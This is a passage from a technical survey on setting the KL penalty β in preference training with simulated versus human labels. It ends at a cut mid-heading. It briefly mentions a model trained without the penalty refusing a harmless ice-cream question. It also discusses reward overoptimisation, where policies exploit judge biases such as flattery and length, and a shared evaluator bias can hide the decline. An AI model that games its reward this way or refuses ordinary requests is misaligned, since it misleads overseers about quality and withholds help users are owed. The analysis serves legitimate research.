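A model mislabels some kinds of response pairs more often than others. In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft method for mixing human and AI labels, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label pairs of responses and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored the response GPT-4o preferred above the other. GPT-4o's labels mostly matched human ones where the gap was large, but accuracy fell as the gap shrank. Near the bottom of the ranking, so many labels were wrong that the method reverses some of them.

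Xu and colleagues collected human labels for only 6–7% of the data, chosen from the doubtful end of the ranking. This raised accuracy in predicting human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 78.8% to 88.0% on Reddit summaries. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs made little difference. Repeated retraining without human labels didn't help either, and accuracy on the dialogues stayed between 73.5% and 75.7% over five rounds. Random errors ought to average out at least partly, so many of GPT-4o's errors were probably systematic. Systematic errors call for a stronger KL penalty, unlike mere uncertainty over close pairs.

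Human labels are also inconsistent in systematic ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had different people judge the same pair of answers in opposite orders and found marked inconsistency, especially on harder questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled opinion on questions of value and make one up on the spot. In two human-feedback datasets, it found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Human labels on contested topics may therefore need a larger β than a simulator that flips labels at random suggests.

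### Variety of opinion

Some disagreement between people is a real difference in taste, which asking the same people again would not remove. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of this disagreement by cause and found that people disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, and when and how a model should refuse a request.

Model judges vary less than human judges. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research ideas, with ties allowed. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, a person and a model 64–65%, and the two models 82%. In every pairing, the judges preferred opposite ideas only 7–10% of the time, so most of the difference came from one judge calling a tie when the other did not. The 44% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 30% to 58%.

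The effect on reward scale can be large. Suppose 60% of annotators like short answers, 40% like long ones, and each follows their taste 90% of the time. Together they choose the short answer 58% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.32. A simulated annotator that follows the majority taste 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, nearly seven times as much, though both favour the short answer. On pairs like this, the β from simulation would be far too large for human labels. On factual questions where everyone agrees, β might need no correction, so no single conversion factor would work for a mixed dataset.

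How much people differ depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that for open-ended requests, GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.24 with human ratings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that paper's best-known claim, that different models write nearly identical answers, but not these correlations.

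### Differing biases

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured biases separately in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers so that each version differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on the same large preference dataset, and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

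Across all the features, the automated judgements differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people also favoured lists, and the reward models' preferences differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they differed more than half the time. The language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

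Reward models can also exaggerate a slight preference in their training labels. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. On pairs rewritten to isolate a feature such as jargon, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices, but −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that isolating a feature made it more noticeable to people, which may explain some of the difference.

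If a simulator rates flattery higher than people do, training on its reward model should start to lower quality, as judged by people, at a shorter KL distance. The best β will then be larger for simulated labels than for human ones. Removing a bias beforehand also has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing the lengths of answers in the data weakens length bias, but also lowers overall accuracy and more than doubles the failure rate on prompts where people want a longer answer.

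Position bias is different because developers can cancel it by averaging over both orders. Lee and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM 2 models. When the order was reversed, the largest model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest for 56%. If a model gives 90% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50%, which is a tie. For the smallest model this would happen on more than half the pairs, which should lower the reward scale and the best β. Newer models still have position bias. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 was only 72–76% consistent under reversed orders when judging significance and clarity.

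### A bias shared by simulator and evaluator

A bias is hardest to notice when the model that labels the training data and the model that evaluates the results share it. Suppose a simulated annotator favours long answers. The reward model learns this preference, and training makes the policy's answers longer. An evaluator that also favours long answers will rate them highly, even after the extra length stops being useful.

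The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO can illustrate the size of the mistake. With the invented values u = 2 and v = 1 used earlier, true quality rises by d(2 − ln d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. Assume that length grows in step with d and that the evaluator adds one point per unit of d for it:

| KL distance | True gain | Gain according to the biased evaluator |
|---|---|---|
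| 7.4 nats | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 nats | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 55 nats | 0 | 7.4 |
| 148 nats | −6.1 | 6.1 |

True quality peaks at a KL distance of 7.4 nats, but the evaluator's score keeps rising until 55 nats, where all of the improvement in true quality has disappeared. If KL distance is proportional to 1/β², as in the Gaussian model, the β that scores highest with the evaluator is about 2.7 times too small. An evaluator without the bias would have detected the decline soon after 7.4 nats, even with the same biased training labels.

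People also favour long answers to some extent, so human evaluators can miss part of the same problem. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on AI and human labels wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, respectively, compared with 132 for the supervised model. Human judges preferred these summaries to the supervised model's 71% and 73% of the time, but adjusting for length reduced these figures to 59% and 61%.

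Ivison and colleagues tested a similar case by training Tülu 2 13B, an open language model, with PPO against reward models trained on GPT-4's ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is also the judge, the win rate was highest at the lowest β they plotted, 0.025. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell substantially at low β. They think this difference probably arose because GPT-4 supplied the preferences for both training and AlpacaEval 2.

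Longer training produced the same split. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass. Performance on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half a pass. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have judged the longest run the safest choice.

The AlpacaEval 2 scores already included a correction for length, so the shared bias was probably a broader preference for the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly. But people might have preferred the low-β answers too, since a model can become more pleasant to talk to while getting worse at arithmetic. The experiment had no human judges, so it can't separate the two explanations.

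### Differences in prompts and responses

Human and simulated datasets often differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. Ivison and colleagues examined how much this matters in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middling or weakest models gave average benchmark scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Scores varied more with the source of the prompts, averaging from 56.7 to 58.9, but these subsets also ranged in size from 811 pairs to about 21,000.

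All of these runs used the same β, so they can't show whether the best value changed. The best β should probably be larger for pairs that are easy to tell apart, as in the *β-DPO* experiments, and for responses that other models wrote, because a reward model trained on them learns less about the policy's own text. A developer can keep both factors the same by having the simulator and the human annotators label the same pairs.

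### Why high agreement is not enough

High agreement doesn't guarantee the right β, even on identical pairs, because agreement doesn't measure the strength of preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias more strictly, as any difference between the probability that a person prefers a response and the probability that the AI does. A simulator that favours A 95% of the time when people favour it 60% of the time is badly biased by this definition, although both usually prefer A.

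Agreement is also averaged over ordinary responses, while training pushes the policy toward unusual ones. If a simulator errs on only 2% of pairs, but always by preferring flattery, it agrees with human labels 98% of the time, yet a reward model trained on its labels will reinforce flattery in the policy.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that average agreement rates can mislead. Labels from one prompt matched human preferences on 76.1% of summary pairs, and labels from a more detailed prompt matched on 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, but the reward model for that prompt was less accurate on human preferences, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%. Using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeller cut agreement to 62.7%, but the resulting policy beat the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the largest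 labeller. Agreement on summaries was measured on pairs where the human annotators had been confident, so it probably overstates how well the labeller would do on close pairs.

As simulators improve, their labels should need fewer corrections, but an automated evaluator may become less likely to catch the errors that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate, or when they have the same developer or architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), decision models and language models agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of the decision models' confident errors.

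### Training on human and AI labels

Training on each kind of label gives a more direct comparison, and the results are often close. The table shows win rates against the supervised model. People judged the answers in the first two rows, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them in the last two.

| Comparison | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Lee and colleagues, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
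| Xu and colleagues, summaries | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | 49.2% | 55.7% |

Lee and colleagues also trained models to avoid harmful answers. People rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the model trained with human labels, and 64% from the supervised model. For summaries, combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

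"RLAIF vs. RLHF" trains with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and reports a single KL coefficient, β = 0.05. Its objective multiplies the reward by 1 − β, so this equals about 0.053 in the usual form, which leaves the reward unscaled. Policies trained on AI and human labels had similar win rates, which shows that one coefficient can give good results with both kinds of labels, but not that it is the best for either. The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate on held-out human preferences, at 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue. A more accurate reward model should tolerate a weaker penalty, so the shared value may have held back the runs on human labels. Soft AI labels and hard human labels probably also gave different reward scales, which would make the same β a stronger penalty in one run than in the other.

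Checkpoint selection could also hide a poor β. Lee and colleagues trained each policy for eight passes and picked four checkpoints with high rewards. A language model then compared their answers with the supervised model's, and the team read about a dozen examples before choosing one checkpoint. If β was too small, choosing an early checkpoint could avoid most of the damage. If the language model's preferences were similar to the AI labeller's, this process could also have favoured checkpoints that people would have liked less.

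Another result from Lee and colleagues may partly reflect reward scale. Instead of using a reward model, they had a language model score each response directly and converted the scores to a scale from −1 to 1. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's preferences. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the direct scores, which don't go out of date as the policy changes. But changing the source of the reward while keeping β fixed also changes the effective strength of the penalty, and they did not test for this.

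Xu and colleagues trained with DPO and report one win rate for each set of labels, without comparing KL coefficients. The β they vary is a setting for filtering data. Their mixed labels did better than purely human ones, with win rates of 62.3% for summaries and 58.1% for dialogue. They attribute this to removing noisy pairs. Cleaner labels should also increase the reward scale, so the best KL coefficient may differ between the mixed and human datasets, and part of the gain could come from using a coefficient that suited the mixed labels better.

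Ivison and colleagues covered the widest range of data. They trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 datasets of human, AI and web preferences, using a β of 0.01 for all of them. They chose this value after trying 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs on one human dataset and one labelled by GPT-4. The GPT-4 dataset, UltraFeedback, gave the best average score, 61.0, compared with 58.1 for the best human dataset. The most closely matched comparison was between AlpacaFarm's human labels, which scored 56.2, and its GPT-4 labels, which scored 56.9, though there were twice as many GPT-4 labels. The β values tried were too far apart to show whether the two pilot datasets needed somewhat different settings, and Ivison and colleagues don't give separate pilot results for each dataset.

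Their PPO runs offer some evidence that reward scale does not play a large role. They did not normalise rewards, and say that training was "quite robust" even though different reward models had very different ranges of scores. However, the best β depended on the reward model, even when the labels were the same. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings, overall performance fell sharply as β dropped below 0.05, while a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same ratings did better at 0.0325. A developer who tunes β in simulation should therefore use a reward model of the same size as the one that will learn from human labels.

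## Coefficient sweeps and published settings from training on human preferences

Most teams that compared simulated and human labels kept β fixed. Other teams have varied it with reward models trained on human labels, or published the value they used. Their preferred values range from 0.01 to 0.2. But each project measures the reward and the penalty differently, so a project with a larger β doesn't necessarily have a stronger penalty.

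### Sweeps judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They ran PPO at a range of KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts. As the KL distance grew, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

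This is direct evidence of overoptimisation with human labels and human judges. However, the published curve plots quality against KL distance, so it shows the best distance for one reward model but not which β would reach that distance in another run. The main models used β = 0.05. Training the larger one (6.7 billion parameters) took about 320 GPU-days, so trying five coefficients at that size would have taken more than four GPU-years. That may be one reason such sweeps are rare.

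In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) plot quality against β itself. They found the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at both 0 and 2, and used 0.02 for their main models. The text describes the plotted scores as human Likert scores, which elsewhere in the paper are hired labellers' ratings of overall quality from 1 to 7. However, the plot's caption calls the level at β = 0 a "reward value", which could suggest that a reward model gave the scores.

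Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 both did well, so being off by a factor of two near the peak probably makes little difference. A tenfold error is riskier. AlpacaFarm's simulated value of 0.002 lies between InstructGPT's best range and zero, where ratings were poor. The InstructGPT paper doesn't show how quickly ratings fall between that range and zero.

The best range for β also depends on whether PPO includes updates on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added updates that made this text more likely, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard tests. These updates pull the policy towards ordinary text even when β is zero, so a run without them might need a stronger KL penalty.

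In a separate sweep, they removed the mixing and raised β as high as 2 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the original pretrained model as the reference policy. Even at 100 times the usual β, the model did not fully recover its performance on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension tests, and its reward on validation prompts dropped significantly. They evaluated this sweep with automated measures rather than human ratings.

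### The SuperHF sweep

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, published a finer sweep of β for PPO. They split a set of human preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. One supplied the rewards for training and the other scored the results. Each score below is an average over 400 responses from the end of a run:

| β | Held-out reward | Share of the best run's gain over β = 0 |
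|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | 0% |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 2% |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 2% |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 9% |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 61% |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | 100% |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | 78% |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 64% |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 67% |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 72% |

The peak at 0.2 is less certain than it looks. In a separate analysis, the scores of an RLHF model's responses had a standard deviation of 1.76. At that spread, an average over 400 responses has a standard error of about 0.09, not counting variation between runs, so the lead of 0.2 over 0.25 could be chance. Mukobi and colleagues also took every other setting from their best earlier run, which had used β = 0.2, so the sweep favoured that value. Retuning the learning rate for each β might have changed which β scored best.

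Doubling β from 0.2 keeps most of the gain and halving it loses nearly all of it, much as in the Gaussian model, but the cause is different. Weak penalties led to low reward here, whereas overoptimisation should have produced high reward and low human ratings. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low reward to unstable training. Across their tuning experiments, 37% of PPO runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward. Tuning in a simulator with the same unstable code could therefore give a similar β even if the simulated labels were nothing like human ones.

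The held-out reward model was also a weak check on overoptimisation, because it was trained on the same kind of data as the training reward model and their scores were similar for most responses. When GPT-4 compared responses from eight models, it rated both of the team's PPO models well below the simpler instruction-tuned ones. The team suspect overoptimisation. If they are right, a human judge might have chosen a β above 0.2 or stopped training earlier.

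SuperHF is an alternative to PPO that fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring of 16 responses. Its default coefficient of 0.23 isn't directly comparable to PPO's 0.2 because its penalty measures KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. Without that penalty, the model responded to a question about how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream by saying that the user had violated community standards. A wider range of coefficients produced both high reward and varied answers when training started from an instruction-tuned model than when it started from plain LLaMA. A coefficient tuned on one starting model may therefore be less safe on another, even with identical labels.

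### Published settings

The table lists these three projects along with values from earlier sections. All the projects trained on human preferences, although Ivison and colleagues also used the same setting for AI labels.

| Project | Year | Model | Algorithm | β | Treatment of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | GPT-3 style, 1.3B and 6.7B | PPO | 0.05 | Shifted so that reference summaries average 0 |
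| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | GPT-3, 1.3B to 175B | PPO with pretraining mix | 0.02 | Shifted so that human-written answers average 0 |
| Dubois and colleagues (AlpacaFarm, human labels) | 2023 | LLaMA 7B | PPO | 0.02 | Advantages normalised in each batch |
| Lee and colleagues (human labels) | 2023 | PaLM 2 | REINFORCE | 0.05 | Multiplied by 1 − β |
| Mukobi and colleagues (PPO baseline) | 2023 | LLaMA 7B | PPO | 0.2 | Whitened |
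| Wu and colleagues (*β-DPO*) | 2024 | Pythia, 410M to 2.8B | DPO | 0.1 at the start | No separate reward model |
| Ivison and colleagues | 2024 | Tülu 2 | DPO | 0.01 | No separate reward model |

The coefficients span a factor of ten within reinforcement learning and within DPO. AlpacaFarm and InstructGPT both used 0.02, but this may be a coincidence, because they differed in how they treated rewards, how long they trained and whether they mixed in pretraining text.

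### Converting between reward scales

As the theory section explained, only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimal policy. If a project's code divides its rewards by 4, it must therefore divide β by 4 as well. Writing D for the KL divergence,

$$\frac{r - \beta D}{4} = \frac{r}{4} - \frac{\beta}{4}\,D$$

Suppose the raw scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the best β for them is 0.2. A developer who divides the scores by their standard deviation then needs β = 0.05 to keep the same optimum. Leaving β at 0.2 would have the same effect as using 0.8 on the raw scores. In the Gaussian model, where KL distance is proportional to 1/β², the policy's KL distance would be a sixteenth as large.

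The constant shifts that Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues applied need no conversion, since only the gaps between scores matter.

Whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to have a standard deviation of 1, and often sets their mean to zero too, so the divisor depends on the prompts and the current policy. In the SuperHF data, Alpaca 7B's scores had a standard deviation of 1.11 on general web questions and 2.28 on prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. If the code divides the scores by these figures before subtracting the penalty, a β of 0.2 corresponds to 0.22 on the raw scores for the first set of prompts and 0.46 for the second. If the code whitens after subtracting the penalty, it divides both terms by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

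Whitening before the penalty might help β transfer from simulated to human labels, because it removes differences in scale. In the Gaussian example, the best β values for the three imperfect reward models were 0.03, 0.015 and 0.03. After dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, the best values become 0.024, 0.024 and 0.035. The first two models differ only in scale and now have the same best β. The third is less accurate, and its best β is about 40% larger, so whitening doesn't correct for differences in accuracy.

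No single change to β can exactly compensate for clipping. If code caps scores at 5, responses that scored 5 and 8 receive the same score, while the gap between scores of 1 and 2 is unchanged. A cap can also remove the extreme scores that cause the worst overoptimisation, so a run with clipping may work with a smaller β than one without it.

### Tokens and response length

InstructGPT's code applies the KL penalty at each token, while the formula in Stiennon and colleagues applies it once to the whole response. The two objectives are the same because the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, and neither project discounts later rewards.

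Averaging the per-token KL penalty instead of summing it changes the meaning of β. A β of 0.05 on the sum is equivalent to 2.4 on the average for a 48-token summary, and to 25 for a 500-token answer. The conversion factor is the response length, so no single factor works for a dataset whose responses vary in length.

The same β also penalizes long responses more when the code sums the KL over tokens. At 0.1 nats of KL per token, a 48-token summary totals 4.8 nats and a 500-token answer totals 50. With β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.24 and 2.5.

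This may partly explain why InstructGPT, which allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens, did best with a KL coefficient below the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used. The two projects are otherwise fairly comparable, since neither rescaled its reward model's scores and labellers in both agreed with one another about 72–73% of the time. But no one has tested whether length accounts for the difference.

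### Estimating the penalty and placing it in the code

Training code can estimate KL divergence from sampled text in several ways. For one token or response, let ρ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The three common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

K1 is the log-ratio used so far. Its individual values can be negative and vary a lot. K3 has the same average but is never negative and usually varies less.

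Code can also use the estimate in two ways. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues did, so that training makes responses with a large penalty less likely. It can instead add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that these options can produce very different updates from the same β.

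Take the earlier toy case with the policy at 90 : 10 between A and B, where the true KL divergence is 0.368. If A's share rises slightly, the divergence increases at a rate of ln 9, or 2.20, per unit of probability. A correct penalty pushes back in proportion to that rate. The table shows how hard each version pushes back on average:

| Estimator | Average value | Push when subtracted from the reward | Push when added to the loss |
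|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.368 | 2.20 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.285 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| K3 | 0.368 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty's average push on the policy is zero. A small increase in A's share raises A's log-ratio and lowers B's by nine times as much, but A is sampled nine times as often, so the effects cancel and β only adds noise. With K3 in the reward, the push has the wrong sign. K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so it penalizes the response that the policy has already made rare and drives the policy even further from the reference.

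Shah and colleagues' results from training language models fitted this pattern. K3 in the reward led to full or partial collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs, and where training was stable, it performed like no penalty. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were stable.

Even the two stable versions scale β differently. In the toy case, K3 in the loss pushes the policy back 1.03 times as hard as it should at 60 : 40, twice as hard at 90 : 10 and about 11 times as hard at 99 : 1. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss, while RLOO and Reinforce++ put K1 in the reward. The same β therefore has a different effect in GRPO than in RLOO, and the size of the difference depends on how far the policy has moved.

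*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms that K2 gives the right gradient when added to the loss, even though its value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes reporting K3's value but updating the model with K2's gradient. It also notes that K2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy, as they do in much large-scale training. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) calculates the divergence over all possible next tokens at each step, rather than using only the sampled one.

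Researchers comparing simulated and human labels can avoid this problem by using the same code for both. The problem arises when they borrow a coefficient that another team tuned in a different library.

### Schedules, learning rates and stopping points

Some projects change β during training. An adaptive controller raises β when the policy's KL distance is above a target and lowers it when the distance is below, so the starting value may matter much less than the target. Mukobi and colleagues took most of their PPO settings from StackLLaMA, an earlier open project, but kept β at 0.2 throughout training, whereas in StackLLaMA it fell from 0.2 to 0.1. Both projects could report a β of 0.2, even though the penalty was half as strong later in StackLLaMA's training.

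The learning rate affects how far the policy moves before training stops. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and picked the final models by human ratings. Without the pretraining mix, every run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged. Raters judged the combined effect of their β of 0.02 and the other settings, so that β may not suit a run with a higher or lower learning rate.

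Differences in training length are even larger. InstructGPT trained on 256,000 responses, or 500 batches of 512, and the team found no benefit in training the smallest model for longer. The Reddit summarisation models trained on a million responses, with four passes over each batch. AlpacaFarm's PPO runs peaked after only 40 to 80 batches of 512. If KL distance grew with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found without a penalty, it would be about 40 to 150 times as large after 500 batches as in AlpacaFarm's best runs. The penalty therefore probably did much more to limit KL distance in InstructGPT than in AlpacaFarm, even though β was the same.

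### Recipes with little or no penalty

Some recent recipes use a very small KL penalty or none, but they are mostly for problems whose answers a program can check. Shah and colleagues report that a widely used recipe by Yu and colleagues (2025) drops the penalty to allow more exploration and save memory, and that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss term. The main experiments by Shah and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and did not use human preferences.

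In those experiments, a larger β consistently lowered performance. With β = 0.05, Qwen 2.5 7B did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by an average relative improvement of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside its training data. Another model, trained to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, performed best without a penalty.

These results don't imply that developers can drop the penalty when training on human preferences. Unlike a reward model, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem usually stays reliable as the policy changes. The InstructGPT sweep, in which people rated the model poorly at β = 0, is much more relevant to that kind of training.

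The reward scales also differ. An answer checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so β means roughly the same thing across projects that use the same code. A reward model trained on human labels has no fixed range, so a β of 0.005 for checked answers and 0.02 for human preferences could represent similar penalties relative to the reward, or very different ones.

A small penalty can still help with checked answers by keeping training stable. Shah and colleagues tested asynchronous training, in which the model learns from responses written by versions of itself that are several updates old. Some runs failed without a penalty but remained stable at β = 0.005 with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference policy closed the gap between runs with and without a penalty. Together with the SuperHF sweep, these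 results suggest that tuning β partly measures the stability of the training code, which may have little to do with the labels.

### The missing simulated runs

Almost none of this evidence includes a matching run on simulated labels. In the InstructGPT sweep, people supplied the training labels and rated the models, so it provides the human half of a proper test of transfer. But Ouyang and colleagues did not repeat the sweep with labels from a language model, so we can't tell whether simulated labels would also have led to 0.01–0.02. The summarisation study also lacks a matching simulated run, and the SuperHF sweep used neither simulated labels nor human judges. AlpacaFarm does include a matching run, but no published sweep.

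Researchers could extend the summarisation study to simulated feedback, because OpenAI released its 64,832 human comparisons. Having a language model relabel them would cost about \$390 at AlpacaFarm's 2023 price of \$6 per thousand. Researchers could then run the same sweep of β on each set of labels and have people judge the results. Recording the spread of each reward model's scores and the KL distance of each run would show how much of any difference in the best β came from reward scale.

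## Comparing methods and searching for coefficients: what simulators predict

Without matching sweeps of β on simulated and human labels, the best evidence for simulators is that they rank training methods much as human feedback does. A developer can infer little about β from this agreement, because the rankings compare the best results of each method, while the right value of β depends on the scale of the reward.

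### Why a ranking survives a change of scale

Suppose simulated and human labels differ only in reward scale, and the scores learned from human labels are s times as far apart. Let W(β) be the win rate a method reaches with a given β. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so

$$W_{\text{human}}(\beta) = W_{\text{sim}}(\beta / s)$$

The curve of win rate against β moves along the β axis without changing shape or height, so the best β becomes s times as large. Each method's best win rate stays the same, so a simulator could rank every method correctly by best win rate even if it were wrong about β by a factor of 1,000.

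Some methods, such as best-of-n and expert iteration, have no β to set. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response, and doubling every score doesn't change which response that is. Expert iteration trains on the responses that best-of-n picks. Among the four preference methods that Dubois and colleagues ranked with both simulated and human labels, rescaling the scores could affect only PPO.

A ranking can also stay the same when simulated and human results differ in ways other than scale. All four methods had higher win rates in AlpacaFarm's human pipeline than in its simulated one, by 8.3 points for PPO, 5.7 for best-of-1024, 3.8 for expert iteration and 1.3 for binary FeedME. The better methods gained more, so the order did not change.

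The argument fails if the developer doesn't tune each method separately for each kind of label. The table gives invented win rates for two methods, A and B, when the human reward scale is four times the simulated one. Each row for human labels is the simulated row moved one column to the right, with a new value at the left:

| | β = 0.0025 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.16 | β = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
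| A, simulated labels | 52% | **56%** | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| B, simulated labels | 46% | 50% | **53%** | 50% | 47% |
| A, human labels | 46% | 52% | **56%** | 51% | 47% |
| B, human labels | 41% | 46% | 50% | **53%** | 50% |

With separate tuning, A beats B by 56% to 53% on both kinds of labels. At a shared β of 0.04, B leads by two points in simulation, but A leads by six on human labels. The simulated ranking would seem wrong, although only the scale has changed. At a shared β of 0.16, B leads on both kinds of labels, so the rankings agree but favour the worse method.

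If the developer instead carries over each method's best β from simulation, A scores 52% on human labels and B scores 50%. The methods are still ranked correctly, but A loses four points and B loses three.

### A sweep of six coefficients

Real methods can work best with different coefficients even when all their labels come from one simulator. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) trained language models on preferences between whole conversations. One model played a teacher, and another played a student whose preferred way of learning was unknown to the teacher. Google's Gemini Ultra read pairs of finished conversations and chose the better one. People supplied no labels, and the goal was to satisfy Gemini Ultra's preferences rather than human ones.

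The team compared three methods for training the teacher. Multi-turn RLHF maximises the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model. Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) uses a model that predicts how likely one conversation is to be preferred to another, and trains the policy to beat its own current version. The variant MTPO-τ trains the policy to beat a mixture of its current version and the reference policy.

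For each method, Shani and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, with 50,000 training steps per model:

| Method | Training signal | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | Reward model score | 0.01 |
| MTPO | Probability of beating the current policy | 0.005 |
| MTPO-τ | Probability of beating the mixture | 0.0025 |

The chosen values differ by a factor of four, and the gap could be larger, because 0.0025 was the lowest value tried. The hyperparameter table lists only the chosen values, so it doesn't show how much worse the neighbouring ones were. MTPO-τ also had more chances to do well, since the team tried three non-zero mixing strengths as well as the six coefficients.

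MTPO and MTPO-τ had small leads that might have disappeared if every method had used the same KL coefficient. With Flan-T5 XL, a smaller Google model, as the judge, MTPO won 56.7% of comparisons with multi-turn RLHF, and MTPO-τ won 56.1% of comparisons with MTPO. The standard deviations across seeds were 5.3 and 3.4 points. A shared coefficient of 0.01 would have been the best setting for multi-turn RLHF but four times the best setting for MTPO-τ.

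Reward scale may explain why the values differ. A Bradley–Terry score gap is the log-odds of a preference, while MTPO uses the probability itself. Near a tie, the probability changes by about a quarter as much as the score gap, so the best β should also be about a quarter as large. A quarter of 0.01 is 0.0025, which is the value chosen for MTPO-τ, but the value for MTPO was 0.005.

The match may be a coincidence, though. The training code normalised the advantages in each batch and added the KL penalty to the loss separately, which should have removed most of the difference in scale. Mixing in the reference policy may also limit drift by itself and so allow a smaller β. If normalised methods still need different coefficients, normalising rewards won't be enough to make β transfer between kinds of labels.

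The ranking of the two methods in the study also stayed the same while the margin varied widely. MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 59% of comparisons when Flan-T5 XL was the judge. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO-τ won 71% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 86% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

### When the ranking changes too

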